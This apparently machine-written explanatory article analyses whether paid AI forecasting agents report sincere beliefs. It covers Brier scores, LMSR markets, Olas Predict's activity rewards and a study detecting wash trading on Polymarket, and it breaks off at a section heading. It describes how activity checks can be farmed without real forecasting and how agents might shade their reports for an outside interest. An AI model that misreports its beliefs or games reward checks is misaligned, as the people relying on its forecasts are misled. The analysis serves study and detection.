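# Telling sincere belief from reward farming when AI agents are paid to forecast

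## What it means for a paid forecast to be sincere

A probabilistic forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. Organisations have long collected such forecasts from experts in weather forecasting, economics and risk analysis. A prediction market produces them by having people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if avian flu appears in the United States before a set date and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain by buying below 30 cents and selling above it, so the market price serves as a rough consensus forecast.

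Some forecasters are now AI agents, programs built around a language model that look things up, reach a decision and act on it with little supervision. They trade in prediction markets and enter forecasting contests, and developers train models on forecasting scores. In each setting, someone offers money, rank or training reward for something measurable and hopes to get an informed opinion in return. But an agent can sometimes collect the reward without forming an opinion, or while reporting one it doesn't hold. A sincere forecast is a reported probability, or a trade, that follows from the agent's belief about the event. Reward farming is activity meant to collect a reward, whatever the agent believes.

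A sincere forecast can be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a mistaken call from them, he is still saying what he believes.

### Belief, for an AI agent

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. To judge forecasts without settling that dispute, we can define an agent's belief about an event as the probability that best explains the agent's answers and choices across situations. This definition implies nothing about whether the agent is conscious.

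Whether a forecast is sincere depends on how the agent acts across situations. If an agent puts an event at 60%, it should expect to gain 0.8 points on average from a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Turning down that bet may mean the 60% was insincere, but people also turn down such bets out of caution or confusion, and nobody concludes that they believe nothing. A pattern over many questions is therefore better evidence about sincerity than a single mismatch, which shows very little.

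Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they put 16 prompts to the model. A few asked how likely the event was. The others asked for a decision, for instance whether to act given a stated probability threshold, or given stated costs for the two kinds of mistake, or whether to take a bet. Then they checked whether a single hidden number per case, z, could account for all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no decisions their model was

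logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1−z)), the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants that they estimated for each prompt. They required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes the action more likely. Without some restriction of this kind the exercise would be empty, because a flexible enough formula can squeeze any behaviour whatever into one number.

They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving z two dimensions did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the model's own stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models scored lower on both measures, and often required a higher probability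 before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

This is decent evidence that an outsider can measure a capable model's belief. But the only stakes were points in a prompt, so the result doesn't show how reliable stated probabilities are when a payment depends on them.

Even without payment, a model's stated probability can leave out some of what it knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability cut the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. It should not have helped if the probability already reflected everything the model knew about the patient. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated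 agent could misreport on purpose and still pass this test, so passing would not prove sincerity.

The belief that matters for a trading agent's sincerity is the one the running agent holds, given its notes and search results. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch and give a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning had come before. An agent that has spent an hour reading about an election may therefore hold a belief that the same underlying model would not hold without that reading.

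### Why the Brier score pays for sincerity

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which a payer can turn into money. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

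Write q for the belief and p for the report. The forecaster expects a score of (1−p)² with probability q and a score of p² with probability 1−q. On average that makes

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The term q(1−q) reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no choice of report changes it. The report matters only through (p−q)², which is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the numbers come out like this:

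| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The report of 0.9 scores better than the honest one whenever the event happens, which the forecaster believes has a 70% chance. It still scores worse on average because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen. The report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any agent can get that score without knowing anything about the event.

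Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. One example is the absolute distance between report and outcome, without squaring. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30. A payer who used this rule would pay forecasters to round their beliefs up to certainty.

The Brier score, however, only weakly discourages small departures from what an agent believes. Because the penalty grows with the square of the departure, reporting a probability 0.05 away from that belief adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. If each full point of Brier score is worth $100, the agent expects to lose 25 cents, so any outside payment above 25 cents for shading the report would outweigh the loss.

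The proof also assumes that the agent already wants to maximize its average score and is indifferent to risk. With AI agents, the money normally goes to whoever runs them, and the incentive reaches the agent through its instructions, code or training. Friedl and colleagues distinguish between getting a truthful report from an agent whose goals are already fixed, which a scoring rule does, and the harder problem of training an agent to stay honest when nobody is scoring it.

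### A market that pays for accuracy

If every dollar one trader wins in an ordinary market is a dollar another loses, a careful trader should wonder what the person on the other side knows. Economists have proved that rational, risk-neutral traders in that position will not trade at all. Real people trade anyway, but markets with few buyers and sellers remain a practical problem. Chen and Pennock describe a remedy called an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and that a sponsor allows to lose money.

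The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. For a yes-or-no question, let q₁ be the number of Yes contracts that traders hold and q₂ the number of No contracts. (These are share counts and have nothing to do with the belief q above.) Each contract pays $1 if it turns out right. The market maker keeps a running total

C = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

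and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of a Yes contract is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and the two prices always add up to 1.

With b = 100 and no contracts sold, both prices start at 0.50. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 should buy Yes until its price reaches 0.70, which takes about 85 contracts and costs $51.08. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses the $51.08 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $8.23. Buying until the price reached 0.90 would turn that into an expected loss of $7.14. The trader does best by moving the price to the belief and stopping there, for the same reason that an honest report is best under the Brier score. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that anyone trading in an LMSR market in effect faces a logarithmic scoring rule, which, like the Brier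 score, is proper.

The sponsor's loss, which pays traders for their information, is capped. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the loss as b times the logarithm of the winning outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. The closing price cannot exceed 1, so a market that opens at 0.50 can cost the sponsor at most b · ln 2, or about $69 when b is 100. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the cost depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between (so buying and selling back nets nothing).

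The incentive to trade honestly holds for someone who trades once. A trader who can come back may do better by first pushing the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting from correcting the price, which Chen and Pennock call bluffing. A price also never reflects belief alone, as Hassoun (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*. For example, if a trader buys ten Yes contracts at an opening price of 0.50, the price rises to about 0.52 when the liquidity parameter b is 100 and to about 0.73 when b is 10, even though the trader's opinion is the same in both markets. Hassoun also notes that on exchanges where traders post their own offers, people whose beliefs lie close to the current price have little reason to post anything, so the visible offers overstate how extreme opinion is.

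### Where the pay comes from

An agent's total pay can have three parts:

total pay = accuracy pay + activity pay + outside interests

Accuracy pay, such as Brier-based payments and LMSR profits, depends on the agent's report or trade and on the outcome. Activity pay, or an activity reward, depends on how much the agent does, not on how accurate it is. Outside interests are whatever the agent or its owner gains elsewhere from the price, the report or the outcome, for example through a holding in a related market or a client who wants a high number.

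The simplest activity payment is a flat bonus for taking part. Gneiting and Raftery observe that adding an amount that does not depend on the report keeps a proper scoring rule proper. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 × (0.25 − Brier score), which gives nothing for an uninformed forecast of 0.5, and adds $10 for taking part. An agent that believes 0.7 expects $14 from reporting 0.7 and $10 from reporting either 0.9 or 0.5. The $4 advantage of reporting honestly is the same as it would be without the bonus.

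But look at the agent that has not done any research. Say an hour of searching would move it from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chances. The search is worth $4 in expected accuracy pay, with or without the bonus. If it costs $5, the agent skips it, reports 0.5 and collects $10. The sponsor has paid for a forecast and received a coin flip. (Extra terms can be harmless when they only police form. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, reward a forecasting model with the Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted answers. The penalty vanishes once the format is right, so the best forecast stays where it was.)

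If a payer adds a bonus of $1 per report to the same accuracy formula, the agent's best answer to any single question is still its belief, but more questions become worth answering. An agent that knows nothing about a thousand questions can enter 0.5 on each and collect $1,000 in bonuses, and each additional entry takes a program almost no extra work. A bonus for each trade has the same effect whenever it exceeds the trade's fees and losses.

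Unlike a participation bonus, an outside interest in the forecast biases the report. Suppose accuracy is worth $100 per point of Brier score, and the agent's owner also gains $20 times the published probability, p. If the agent believes the probability is q, it does best by maximising 20p − 100(p−q)², so it reports q + 0.1. For example, it reports 0.8 when it believes 0.7. In general, as long as the result stays below 1, a side interest of s and accuracy stakes of k shift the report by s/(2k), so raising the accuracy stakes reduces the bias without eliminating it.

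The problem is harder when the agent has a stake in the event itself rather than in the report. A hotel owner who loses money when it rains might buy "rain" contracts for more than she thinks they are worth, as insurance. Her trade reflects both what she believes and what rain would cost her, and Hanson points out that no observer can separate the two without further assumptions. He adds that simple scoring rules have nevertheless worked well in practice with human experts, including weather forecasters. That is reassuring mainly when the forecaster has little other stake in the event, and less so for an agent whose owner holds positions in a dozen related markets.

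### Four ways a paid forecast goes wrong

Insincerity takes several forms, and they call for different evidence.

1. A misreported belief. The agent has a view and reports something else, like the 0.8 above from an agent that believes 0.7. The final score on one question cannot expose this, because 0.8 is a perfectly respectable forecast. Exposing it takes other answers or choices by the same agent that fit 0.7 better.
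2. An empty report. The agent submits a number with no belief behind it, such as 0.5 on a thousand questions it has not read. The telltale sign is that the number predicts nothing else the agent says or does.
3. An empty trade. Someone buys with one account and sells with another, and afterwards nobody's position or risk has really changed, though the recorded volume has gone up. The usual name is a wash trade. An investigator can look for one in the trading record without knowing anything about what the trader believed.
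4. A trade meant to move the price or the outcome, which is manipulation. The bluffer above is one case. Chen and Pennock give another: a company runs an internal market on when a piece of software will ship, and a developer who has bought contracts on the date then acts to make them pay off. The developer's forecast may turn out to be excellent.

Activity pay mostly encourages empty reports and empty trades, while outside interests mostly encourage misreporting and manipulation. There are exceptions, since the market's own accuracy pay can be enough to motivate bluffing. The categories can also overlap. For example, someone who trades between their own accounts to set a misleading price is both making empty trades and manipulating the market.

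Some behaviour that looks suspicious is not on the list. The hotel owner's purchase is a poor forecast of rain because it does not follow from her belief alone, but she has taken on a real position and is deceiving nobody. An agent that copies the current market price into a contest is harder to classify, because its submission looks the same whether or not it believes the number. If it would also bet and plan by that number, the number is its belief under the definition above, and the report is sincere even if it adds little to what the market already showed. If it would drop the number when a real decision depended on it, the report is empty.

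## Olas Predict: AI traders paid for activity

Olas Predict is a group of AI agents that create, trade and settle prediction markets with very little human involvement. It runs on Olas, a blockchain network originally called Autonolas. A company called Valory develops the trading agents. Olas has its own token, OLAS, and people who lock up their OLAS vote on where newly issued tokens go, an arrangement known as a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation).

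The owner of a trading agent can earn both accuracy pay and an activity reward. Accuracy pay is the profit the agent makes when it buys contracts for less than they turn out to be worth. The activity reward is additional OLAS that the owner can receive by depositing some OLAS and keeping the agent busy.

The two trading agents are Omenstrat and Polystrat. Omenstrat, called Prediction Trader until January 2026, has traded since July 2023 on Omen, a market on the Gnosis blockchain. Polystrat launched in February 2026 and trades on Polymarket, a much larger market.

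### One trade, from question to settlement

An agent called a market creator gathers recent headlines and has a language model turn them into questions, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates this month. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, by Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues, describes how the creator then collects questions from an approval service and sends the transactions that open and fund a market on Omen. *The Prediction Agent Economy*, an early essay by a co-founder of the project, notes that these creators had no real profit motive and simply followed current events.

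Next a trader finds the market. Omenstrat's default settings, listed in Valory's *omenstrat-quickstart*, restrict the trader to English-language questions from one creator that close within ten days. The trader has no forecasting model of its own, so it pays another agent, a "mech", for a probability. The mech looks up recent news, passes it to a language model and returns one number for Yes and one for No. The trader usually picks the mech tool that has been most accurate so far, but a setting of 0.1 makes it try others some of the time.

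Say the mech returns 0.7 for Yes and the market price is 0.50. The creator has funded the market with 10 xDAI (a currency that tracks the US dollar), and the trader bets 1 xDAI. Omen's automated market maker keeps the product of its Yes and No holdings constant, so leaving fees aside, the trader gets 1.91 Yes contracts and the price rises to about 0.55. The trader gains 0.91 xDAI if the bank cuts rates and loses 1 xDAI if it doesn't. With a belief of 0.7, the trader's expected profit is 0.34 xDAI.

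By default, Omenstrat bets a fixed amount, so it would bet the same on a forecast of 0.9 as on one of 0.7. Its trades therefore show which side the mech favoured but little about how strongly. Owners can switch to the Kelly criterion, which bets more as the gap between forecast and price widens. For a forecast p and a price m, it stakes a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of the available money. At a price of 0.5, that is 40% for a forecast of 0.7 and 80% for 0.9, though Valory's suggested settings cap each bet at 2 xDAI. Polystrat offers both options but uses the Kelly-based one by default.

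When the answer should be known, an agent called a closer pays a mech to find it and then settles the market. The trader collects any winnings.

A trade like this can be sincere even though the trader buys its forecast from another program, as long as the trader consistently bets according to that forecast.

### The stake, the check and the payout

Olas calls its activity reward Proof of Active Agent. The reward comes from a staking contract, a blockchain program that holds deposits and pays out tokens by rules that cannot change after launch. Anyone can set one up. A contract needs at least 0.5% of the votes in a funding period to receive newly issued OLAS. Olas' *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization* gives the maximum as 60,000 OLAS per contract per period.

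The owner first registers the agent and deposits the required stake. Valory's *OLAS AI agents*, a setup guide, lists one contract for Olas Predict traders that has 100 places and requires a stake of 100 OLAS, and another that has 20 places and requires 1,000 OLAS. The agent must stay staked for about three days before the owner can withdraw. Owners can also run the agent without staking.

The contract then checks activity at regular intervals. For traders, Moscatiello and colleagues describe a check on how many requests the agent has sent to mechs. If N(t) is the agent's running total of requests at time t, and the previous check was at time s, the agent passes when

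N(t) − N(s) ≥ ρ · (t − s)

where ρ is the required rate, which each contract sets for itself. An agent that passes earns a fixed number of tokens for each second since the last check. An agent that fails earns nothing for that interval, and after two failures in a row the contract evicts it.

This contract measures the number of requests, although Moscatiello and colleagues write that it distributes rewards "based on trader performance". A request counts even if the mech's answer was bad or the trader never used it. The total can therefore be inflated by accident. According to Valory's documentation, an agent can keep paying for answers it cannot use when a mech tool temporarily returns invalid results, and each of those requests would still count.

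The payout is also all or nothing, so requests beyond the required number earn no extra reward. By default, Omenstrat's agent stops trading once it has done enough to collect its reward. The setting that controls this is STOP_TRADING_IF_STAKING_KPI_MET, where "KPI" (key performance indicator) means the activity target.

That default is telling because a trader that expected to profit from its next bet would have no reason to stop when it met a quota. The default could have an innocent purpose, such as protecting a small owner's money from an agent that may lose it, but it still ends the day's trading when the agent meets its activity target rather than when it runs out of good bets.

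Polystrat's owners could also earn activity rewards, according to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026). Each staking contract can have its own activity check, so the rule for Polymarket traders may differ from the one for Omen traders.

### When the reward alone is worth collecting

Let R be the daily reward in dollars, n the number of requests needed to earn it, c the price of a request, and L the expected daily loss on bets, including fees. Running the agent for the reward pays when

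R > n · c + L

The agent's accuracy enters only through L. Suppose it spends B dollars a day on contracts at an average price m, a share a of them pay off, and fees come to F. Then

L = B · (1 − a/m) + F

A better forecaster has a higher a and a smaller loss, or a profit. But the check counts requests, not bets, so an owner who modified the software could set B to zero. The condition would then be R > n · c, which doesn't depend on accuracy. The cheapest way to farm this reward is to buy forecasts and discard them, which involves no false forecasts or wash trades but informs nobody.

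Whether it pays depends on the token's price. Staking Rewards' *Autonolas Staking* lists OLAS at $0.03. Valory's documentation lists an optional mech subscription at 1 xDAI for 100 credits, or about a cent per request if each request uses one credit. The table assumes a round annual reward of 100% of the stake and adds a hypothetical token price of $1 for comparison.

| Stake | OLAS price | Reward per day | Requests it covers at $0.01 each |
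|---|---|---|---|
| 100 OLAS | $0.03 | $0.008 | 0 |
| 1,000 OLAS | $0.03 | $0.08 | 8 |
| 100 OLAS | $1 | $0.27 | 27 |
| 1,000 OLAS | $1 | $2.74 | 273 |

At $0.03 per token, the smaller stake earns too little to buy one forecast a day, while the larger one earns enough for eight, before any losses on bets. The deposit can also lose value. At that price 1,000 OLAS is worth $30, and a 10% fall in the token would cancel out more than a month of rewards. So farming these two contracts looks unattractive unless the yield is well above 100% or requests cost much less than a cent, though under the same rules it would be easily profitable at $1 per token.

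The token price also determines how much accuracy matters to the owner. An agent with the larger stake might buy 20 forecasts a day for $0.20 and spend $2.50 on five bets at an average price of 0.70, with a cent in fees on each. If 68% of its bets win, it loses 12 cents a day on trading. If 75% win, it makes 13 cents. With OLAS at $1, the owner clears $2.42 a day in the first case and $2.67 in the second, and so has little reason to improve the forecasts. With OLAS at $0.03, the owner loses 24 cents a day in the first case and roughly breaks even in the second. Trading results therefore start to determine whether the agent is worth running only once the activity reward is small.

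An owner whose agent earns more than it costs to run can increase the profit by running more agents. Olas' *Q1 2026* (2026) announced that users could run as many agents as they liked, each with its own wallet and stake, and that a new auto-run feature would run them one after another. The limits are each contract's number of places and its funding. At $0.03 per token, the maximum of 60,000 OLAS is worth $1,800 per funding period, shared among all the agents in that contract.

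### What 68% accuracy can and cannot tell

Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reported that 362 Omenstrat agents made at least one transaction on 14 June 2026, and that Omenstrat had recorded 14.3 million transactions since July 2023. Over the previous 30 days, an average of 375 agents were active each day, and they made about 521,000 transactions in total, or roughly 46 per agent per day. Their predictions were right 68% of the time.

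Most of those transactions are probably not bets. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (January 2026) counted over 13 million transactions across Olas Predict, of which 10 million were between agents, a category that includes buying forecasts from mechs. The activity check rewards this kind of transaction, so the total is a poor measure of how much forecasting or trading people wanted.

The 68% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A program with no information about the questions could always back the market favourite, the side that costs more than 50 cents. If market prices are reliable, it would win as often as the average favourite's price implies. Where favourites cost 68 cents on average, it would be right 68% of the time and make no profit. An agent can raise its accuracy further just by choosing questions with stronger favourites.

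Olas' *Omenstrat* describes an agent that leans towards likely winners. It trades in the markets where it has the highest confidence, and the suggested Kelly settings skip a market when the mech's probability is below 0.5. Such an agent would pass up a contract that costs 20 cents when the mech puts its chance of winning at 35%. If that estimate is right, the contract is an excellent bet, even though it loses about two times in three. An agent that avoids such bets will have a better accuracy figure but may have a worse return.

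Profit depends on the price paid as well as the win rate. An agent that wins 68% of its bets earns about 13% on its money if it pays 60 cents per contract, breaks even at 68 cents, and loses about 9% at 75 cents. A Polymarket wallet named olas-atatakai may be an example, although only the name suggests that an Olas agent runs it. Accrue's *olas-atatakai* lists a win rate of 66.3% over 107 trades and a return of −3.1%. The wallet shows that a trader can lose money despite a decent win rate. It isn't evidence about Olas agents in general, because with so few trades, chance alone could move the win rate by about nine points either way.

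On Omen, equally accurate agents can also expect different profits, because they largely trade among themselves and against the money that market creators put in. In the earlier example, the market has 10 xDAI of funding and an opening price of 0.50. Suppose six agents buy the same forecast, which is right 68% of the time, and bet 1 xDAI each on Yes, one after another. The first agent expects to gain about 30 cents. The fifth pays an average of 68 cents per contract and roughly breaks even, and the sixth expects to lose 4 cents.

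The early gains in that example come from the creator's funding, much as profits in an LMSR market come from the sponsor's subsidy. A positive trading return on Omen could therefore reflect a second subsidy, on top of the OLAS rewards. The opening price is also a weak baseline, since nobody with information has traded yet. A fair test would compare each prediction with the price just before the bet. It would also count separate questions rather than bets, because hundreds of agents running similar software on the same question provide far less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would.

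Another reason for caution about the 68% is that closers also consult mechs to find out what happened. If one mech misreads the news when it forecasts and another makes the same mistake when it settles the market, the wrong prediction counts as correct.

Returns before and after staking rewards would answer the owner's question more directly. The Olas page for the prediction agents lists average total return and the OLAS staking rate separately, which is the right division if the return excludes staking rewards. But the results Olas has publicised most come from selected agents rather than averages. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) highlighted agents with accuracy of up to about 74%, and one with a return of 85% for the month to date. Picking out the best agents afterwards proves little about skill. If 375 agents each placed 100 independent bets with a 68% chance of winning, the best of them would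 probably reach around 80% accuracy by luck alone.

### The case for paying anyway

The co-founder's essay recommends staking rewards to get agents running and improving "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable", and the designers never claimed that the agents were already good traders. Agents need markets to trade in, mechs need customers, and developers need data on which tools work. A subsidy can get all of this going before any part would pay for itself. Moscatiello and colleagues expect that some programmes will eventually return more to the DAO than they cost, and that the DAO will spend the surplus on starting others.

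Proof of Active Agent rewards an agent for a step in its research, buying a forecast from a language model, whereas an agent could collect a flat bonus for taking part without doing any research. Moscatiello and colleagues say the check exists because the DAO wants traders to consult models so that they trade intelligently. For an owner who intends to bet anyway, the reward makes research cheaper, which should improve the market price.

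The contract's weakness is that it pays for buying an answer from a mech, whether or not the agent uses it. Someone who wants only the reward should choose the cheapest mech, whereas someone who wants to win bets may pay more for a better one. The contract cannot check which motive is behind a purchase, because the agent uses or ignores the answer on the owner's computer. Moscatiello and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest outside monitoring or cryptographic proofs for work done off the blockchain, but for a single trader they settle for counting requests.

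Some sponsors may be content with activity for its own sake. On its staking page, Olas offers other blockchains "Daily Active Users, on Demand", and the marketplace where traders hire mechs can collect fees for the Olas protocol, as Olas points out to prospective users. A sponsor who wants busy agents and gets them has not lost anything to farmers. The trouble starts when someone else reads the same activity as a sign of demand for forecasts, or of their quality. (Airdrop farming on Polymarket, where traders generate volume in the hope of free tokens, raises a similar problem.)

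A subsidy meant for starting up should eventually end. In May 2026, nearly three years after the first trades, Valory's *A short update on Pearl* (2026) announced further staking incentives for Omenstrat. The DAO may have good reasons to continue, but the extension suggests that trading profits alone were not yet attracting enough owners to the agents.

### What owners actually did

The design lets an owner buy forecasts, ignore them and collect the reward. No published figures show that owners did this, and some evidence suggests they didn't. The standard software chooses mech tools by their accuracy and places real bets, so an owner who runs it unchanged does more than the activity check requires. Most owners probably run it unchanged, since the selling point of the app that distributes it is that they don't have to touch anything.

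Owners' motives are a little clearer than their agents' behaviour. The co-founder's essay gives two main reasons why people run the agents, first staking incentives and then the opportunity for profit. When it was written, traders were the only agents that earned staking rewards. Many owners may want both rewards and profit. An owner who would quit without the reward is farming, in the sense of being there for the payment, but the agent's forecasts are still sincere if every trade follows from them.

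An investigator could settle much of this from the blockchain record by counting how many of each agent's mech requests led to a bet, and how many of those bets were on the side the mech favoured. An agent with thousands of requests and hardly any bets would be a strong candidate for farming, although a cautious trader also passes up many markets. Activity that stops right after the agent reaches its target would be much weaker evidence, because agents stop there by default, whatever their owners intend.

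Another test is whether activity drops when the OLAS rewards stop, as it should if owners run agents mainly to earn them. The May 2026 announcement set up something close to this test, because Valory closed Polystrat to new users and let its staking rewards run until the existing funds were gone, while Omenstrat kept its rewards. Polystrat agents had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets by early April, which provides a baseline for comparison. But Valory made the change because its software was incompatible with Polymarket's new wallet system, and it warned existing users to expect more disruption. A fall in Polystrat's trading after May could therefore come from broken software as easily as from missing rewards. A cleaner test would follow Omenstrat agents past the end of a single staking contract, with the software and the market unchanged, and count how many keep trading.

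## Polymarket: how wash trading was detected and measured

Olas announces in advance what it pays for activity, but many traders on Polymarket seem to have worked for a reward that nobody had yet promised. Polymarket is the largest prediction market that runs on a blockchain, and its users long expected it to issue a token and give some of it to people who had traded there, a giveaway known as an airdrop. Companies often divide an airdrop according to past activity, so anyone who expects one has a reason to trade as much as possible beforehand, whatever they believe about the events. Trading for this reason is called airdrop farming, and the cheapest way to do it is to trade with yourself.

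Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for wash trades in Polymarket's complete record from November 2022 to October 2025, which covers 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million wallets (blockchain accounts) in 102,532 markets. The blockchain shows which wallets traded with each other, but not who owns them or whether the owners traded by hand or with a program. Many of the suspicious trades were fast and regular enough to suggest simple scripts, but the study does not identify any of the traders as AI models.

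### Free accounts and free trades

Polymarket did not check its users' identities, so one person could open thousands of wallets. It charged no trading fees during the period, so passing shares between those wallets cost almost nothing. For users hoping for an airdrop, wash trading was therefore a cheap gamble. US law prohibits wash trading, but Polymarket operated offshore and had officially been closed to US customers since a 2022 settlement with regulators.

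Polymarket's way of displaying volume also made it easy to inflate. The website put a dollar sign in front of the number of contracts traded (usually called shares), whatever they had cost. Schwartz (2024) reported in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* that a share in Hillary Clinton winning that year's election cost one cent and added a dollar to the displayed total. Some markets allow prices as low as a tenth of a cent. At that price, a farmer with $10 can buy 10,000 shares and add $10,000 to the displayed volume each time they change hands.

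The first signs of wash trading were visible without any algorithm. From 14 May 2024 the number of new wallets grew much faster, and tens of thousands of them had names made of a first name and a few random characters, such as "Veronica2nge" and "Maxwellmk3d". A large fraction of these wallets had gained or lost less than a dollar in total. More than half of the wallets that had ever traded by early January 2025 made their first trade after the US election of 5 November 2024, the event that had made Polymarket famous.

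### The MAY wallets

One group of 200 wallets had names beginning with "MAY". On 16 November 2024, eleven days after the election, traders could still bet on whether the Republican candidate had won Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. The wallet MAY20 bought 7,291 Yes shares at 1.7 cents while MAY175 bought the same number of No shares at 98.3 cents. (When bids for Yes and No add up to $1, the exchange creates a new pair of shares.) Together the two wallets paid $7,291 for shares that would pay $7,291 whatever the margin was.

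MAY175 then sold its No shares to a third wallet, MAY176, and bought them back at the same price. The two wallets repeated this for half an hour, while other people made only two trades in the market. Ninety of the trades between them totaled about 656,000 shares, worth $645,000, and required roughly $14,500 of capital.

The loop broke when an outsider offered to buy Yes at 1.8 cents and the exchange matched that offer with MAY176's latest order, leaving both MAY175 and MAY176 holding No shares. MAY175 sold its shares in a trade with MAY20, and MAY176 later sold its shares to other traders. Such interruptions are the main risk in wash trading, but they usually cost little. Over four weeks, the MAY wallets traded 116.5 million shares in 119 markets and lost a combined $57.86.

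This record gives no evidence of what the owner thought about the vote in Pennsylvania. The owner could have made the same ninety trades whether they were certain that the margin was 1.2 points or certain that it wasn't.

### From closed positions to a score

Rapid buying and selling alone doesn't prove wash trading, because market makers do it too. Sirolly and colleagues note that on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, two of the largest traders on the 2012 US presidential election closed more than half of their positions within the same second. They were exploiting price differences, which is legitimate. Looking for closed loops, in which every wallet ends up where it started, can miss wash trading. One outsider can break the loop, as happened to MAY176, and a careful owner can use a different set of wallets each time.

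The Columbia method is instead based on who trades with whom. Ordinary traders on an exchange don't choose their trading partners, so their partners should be a mix of everyone active in the market. A wash trader's partners are mostly the same owner's other wallets, which also repeatedly open and close positions.

Each wallet starts with a score, x⁰, equal to the fraction of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed if it shrinks to 0.5% or less of its peak since the last closure. For example, a wallet that traded 800 shares in markets where it closed its positions and 200 in a market where it held everything to the end starts with a score of 0.8.

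The algorithm then adjusts each score towards the scores of the wallet's partners, over and over, until the scores settle at values that satisfy

x = ½(x⁰ + Bx)

Here x is the list of all the scores, and B records what fraction of each wallet's volume it traded with each other wallet, so Bx gives the average score of each wallet's trading partners, weighted by volume. Half of a wallet's final score comes from its own behaviour and half from its partners' scores. On the Polymarket data, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

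This scoring separates wash traders from market makers. For example, if two wallets close all their positions and trade only with each other, both start with a score of 1 and stay there because each wallet's only partner also scores 1.

Now take a market maker with two customers. The maker buys 100 No shares while the first customer buys 100 Yes, and then sells the No shares to the second customer. Both customers keep their shares until the market settles. The maker has closed its position and starts at 1, while the customers have closed nothing and start at 0. If m is the maker's final score and h is each customer's,

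m = ½(1 + h) and h = ½(0 + m)

which gives m = 2/3 and h = 1/3.

| Round | Each wash wallet | Market maker | Each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Final | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The maker and the wash traders looked identical at the start and differed only in who they traded with. The algorithm flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold, so any threshold between 0.67 and 1 flags the first pair's trades but not the maker's.

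The volume-weighted average score on Polymarket was 0.747. An honest wallet that always closes its positions and trades with a representative mix of partners would therefore score about ½(1 + 0.747), or 0.87, and a fixed threshold of 0.8 would flag it as suspicious.

For this reason Sirolly and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, that best isolates the suspects from everybody else. They measure this by the spillover, which is the fraction of all volume involving at least one suspect wallet that suspects traded with non-suspects. If suspects traded 900 shares among themselves and 20 with outsiders, the spillover is 20/920, or 2.2%. The algorithm uses the threshold with the lowest spillover, and if no threshold brings it down to 10%, it flags nothing in that market. The honest wallet at 0.87 is fairly safe under this rule because many of its partners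 have low scores.

In the Pennsylvania market, the rule gave a threshold of 0.915, with a spillover of 2.2%. The three MAY wallets accounted for 57% of all shares traded there.

### A quarter of all shares traded

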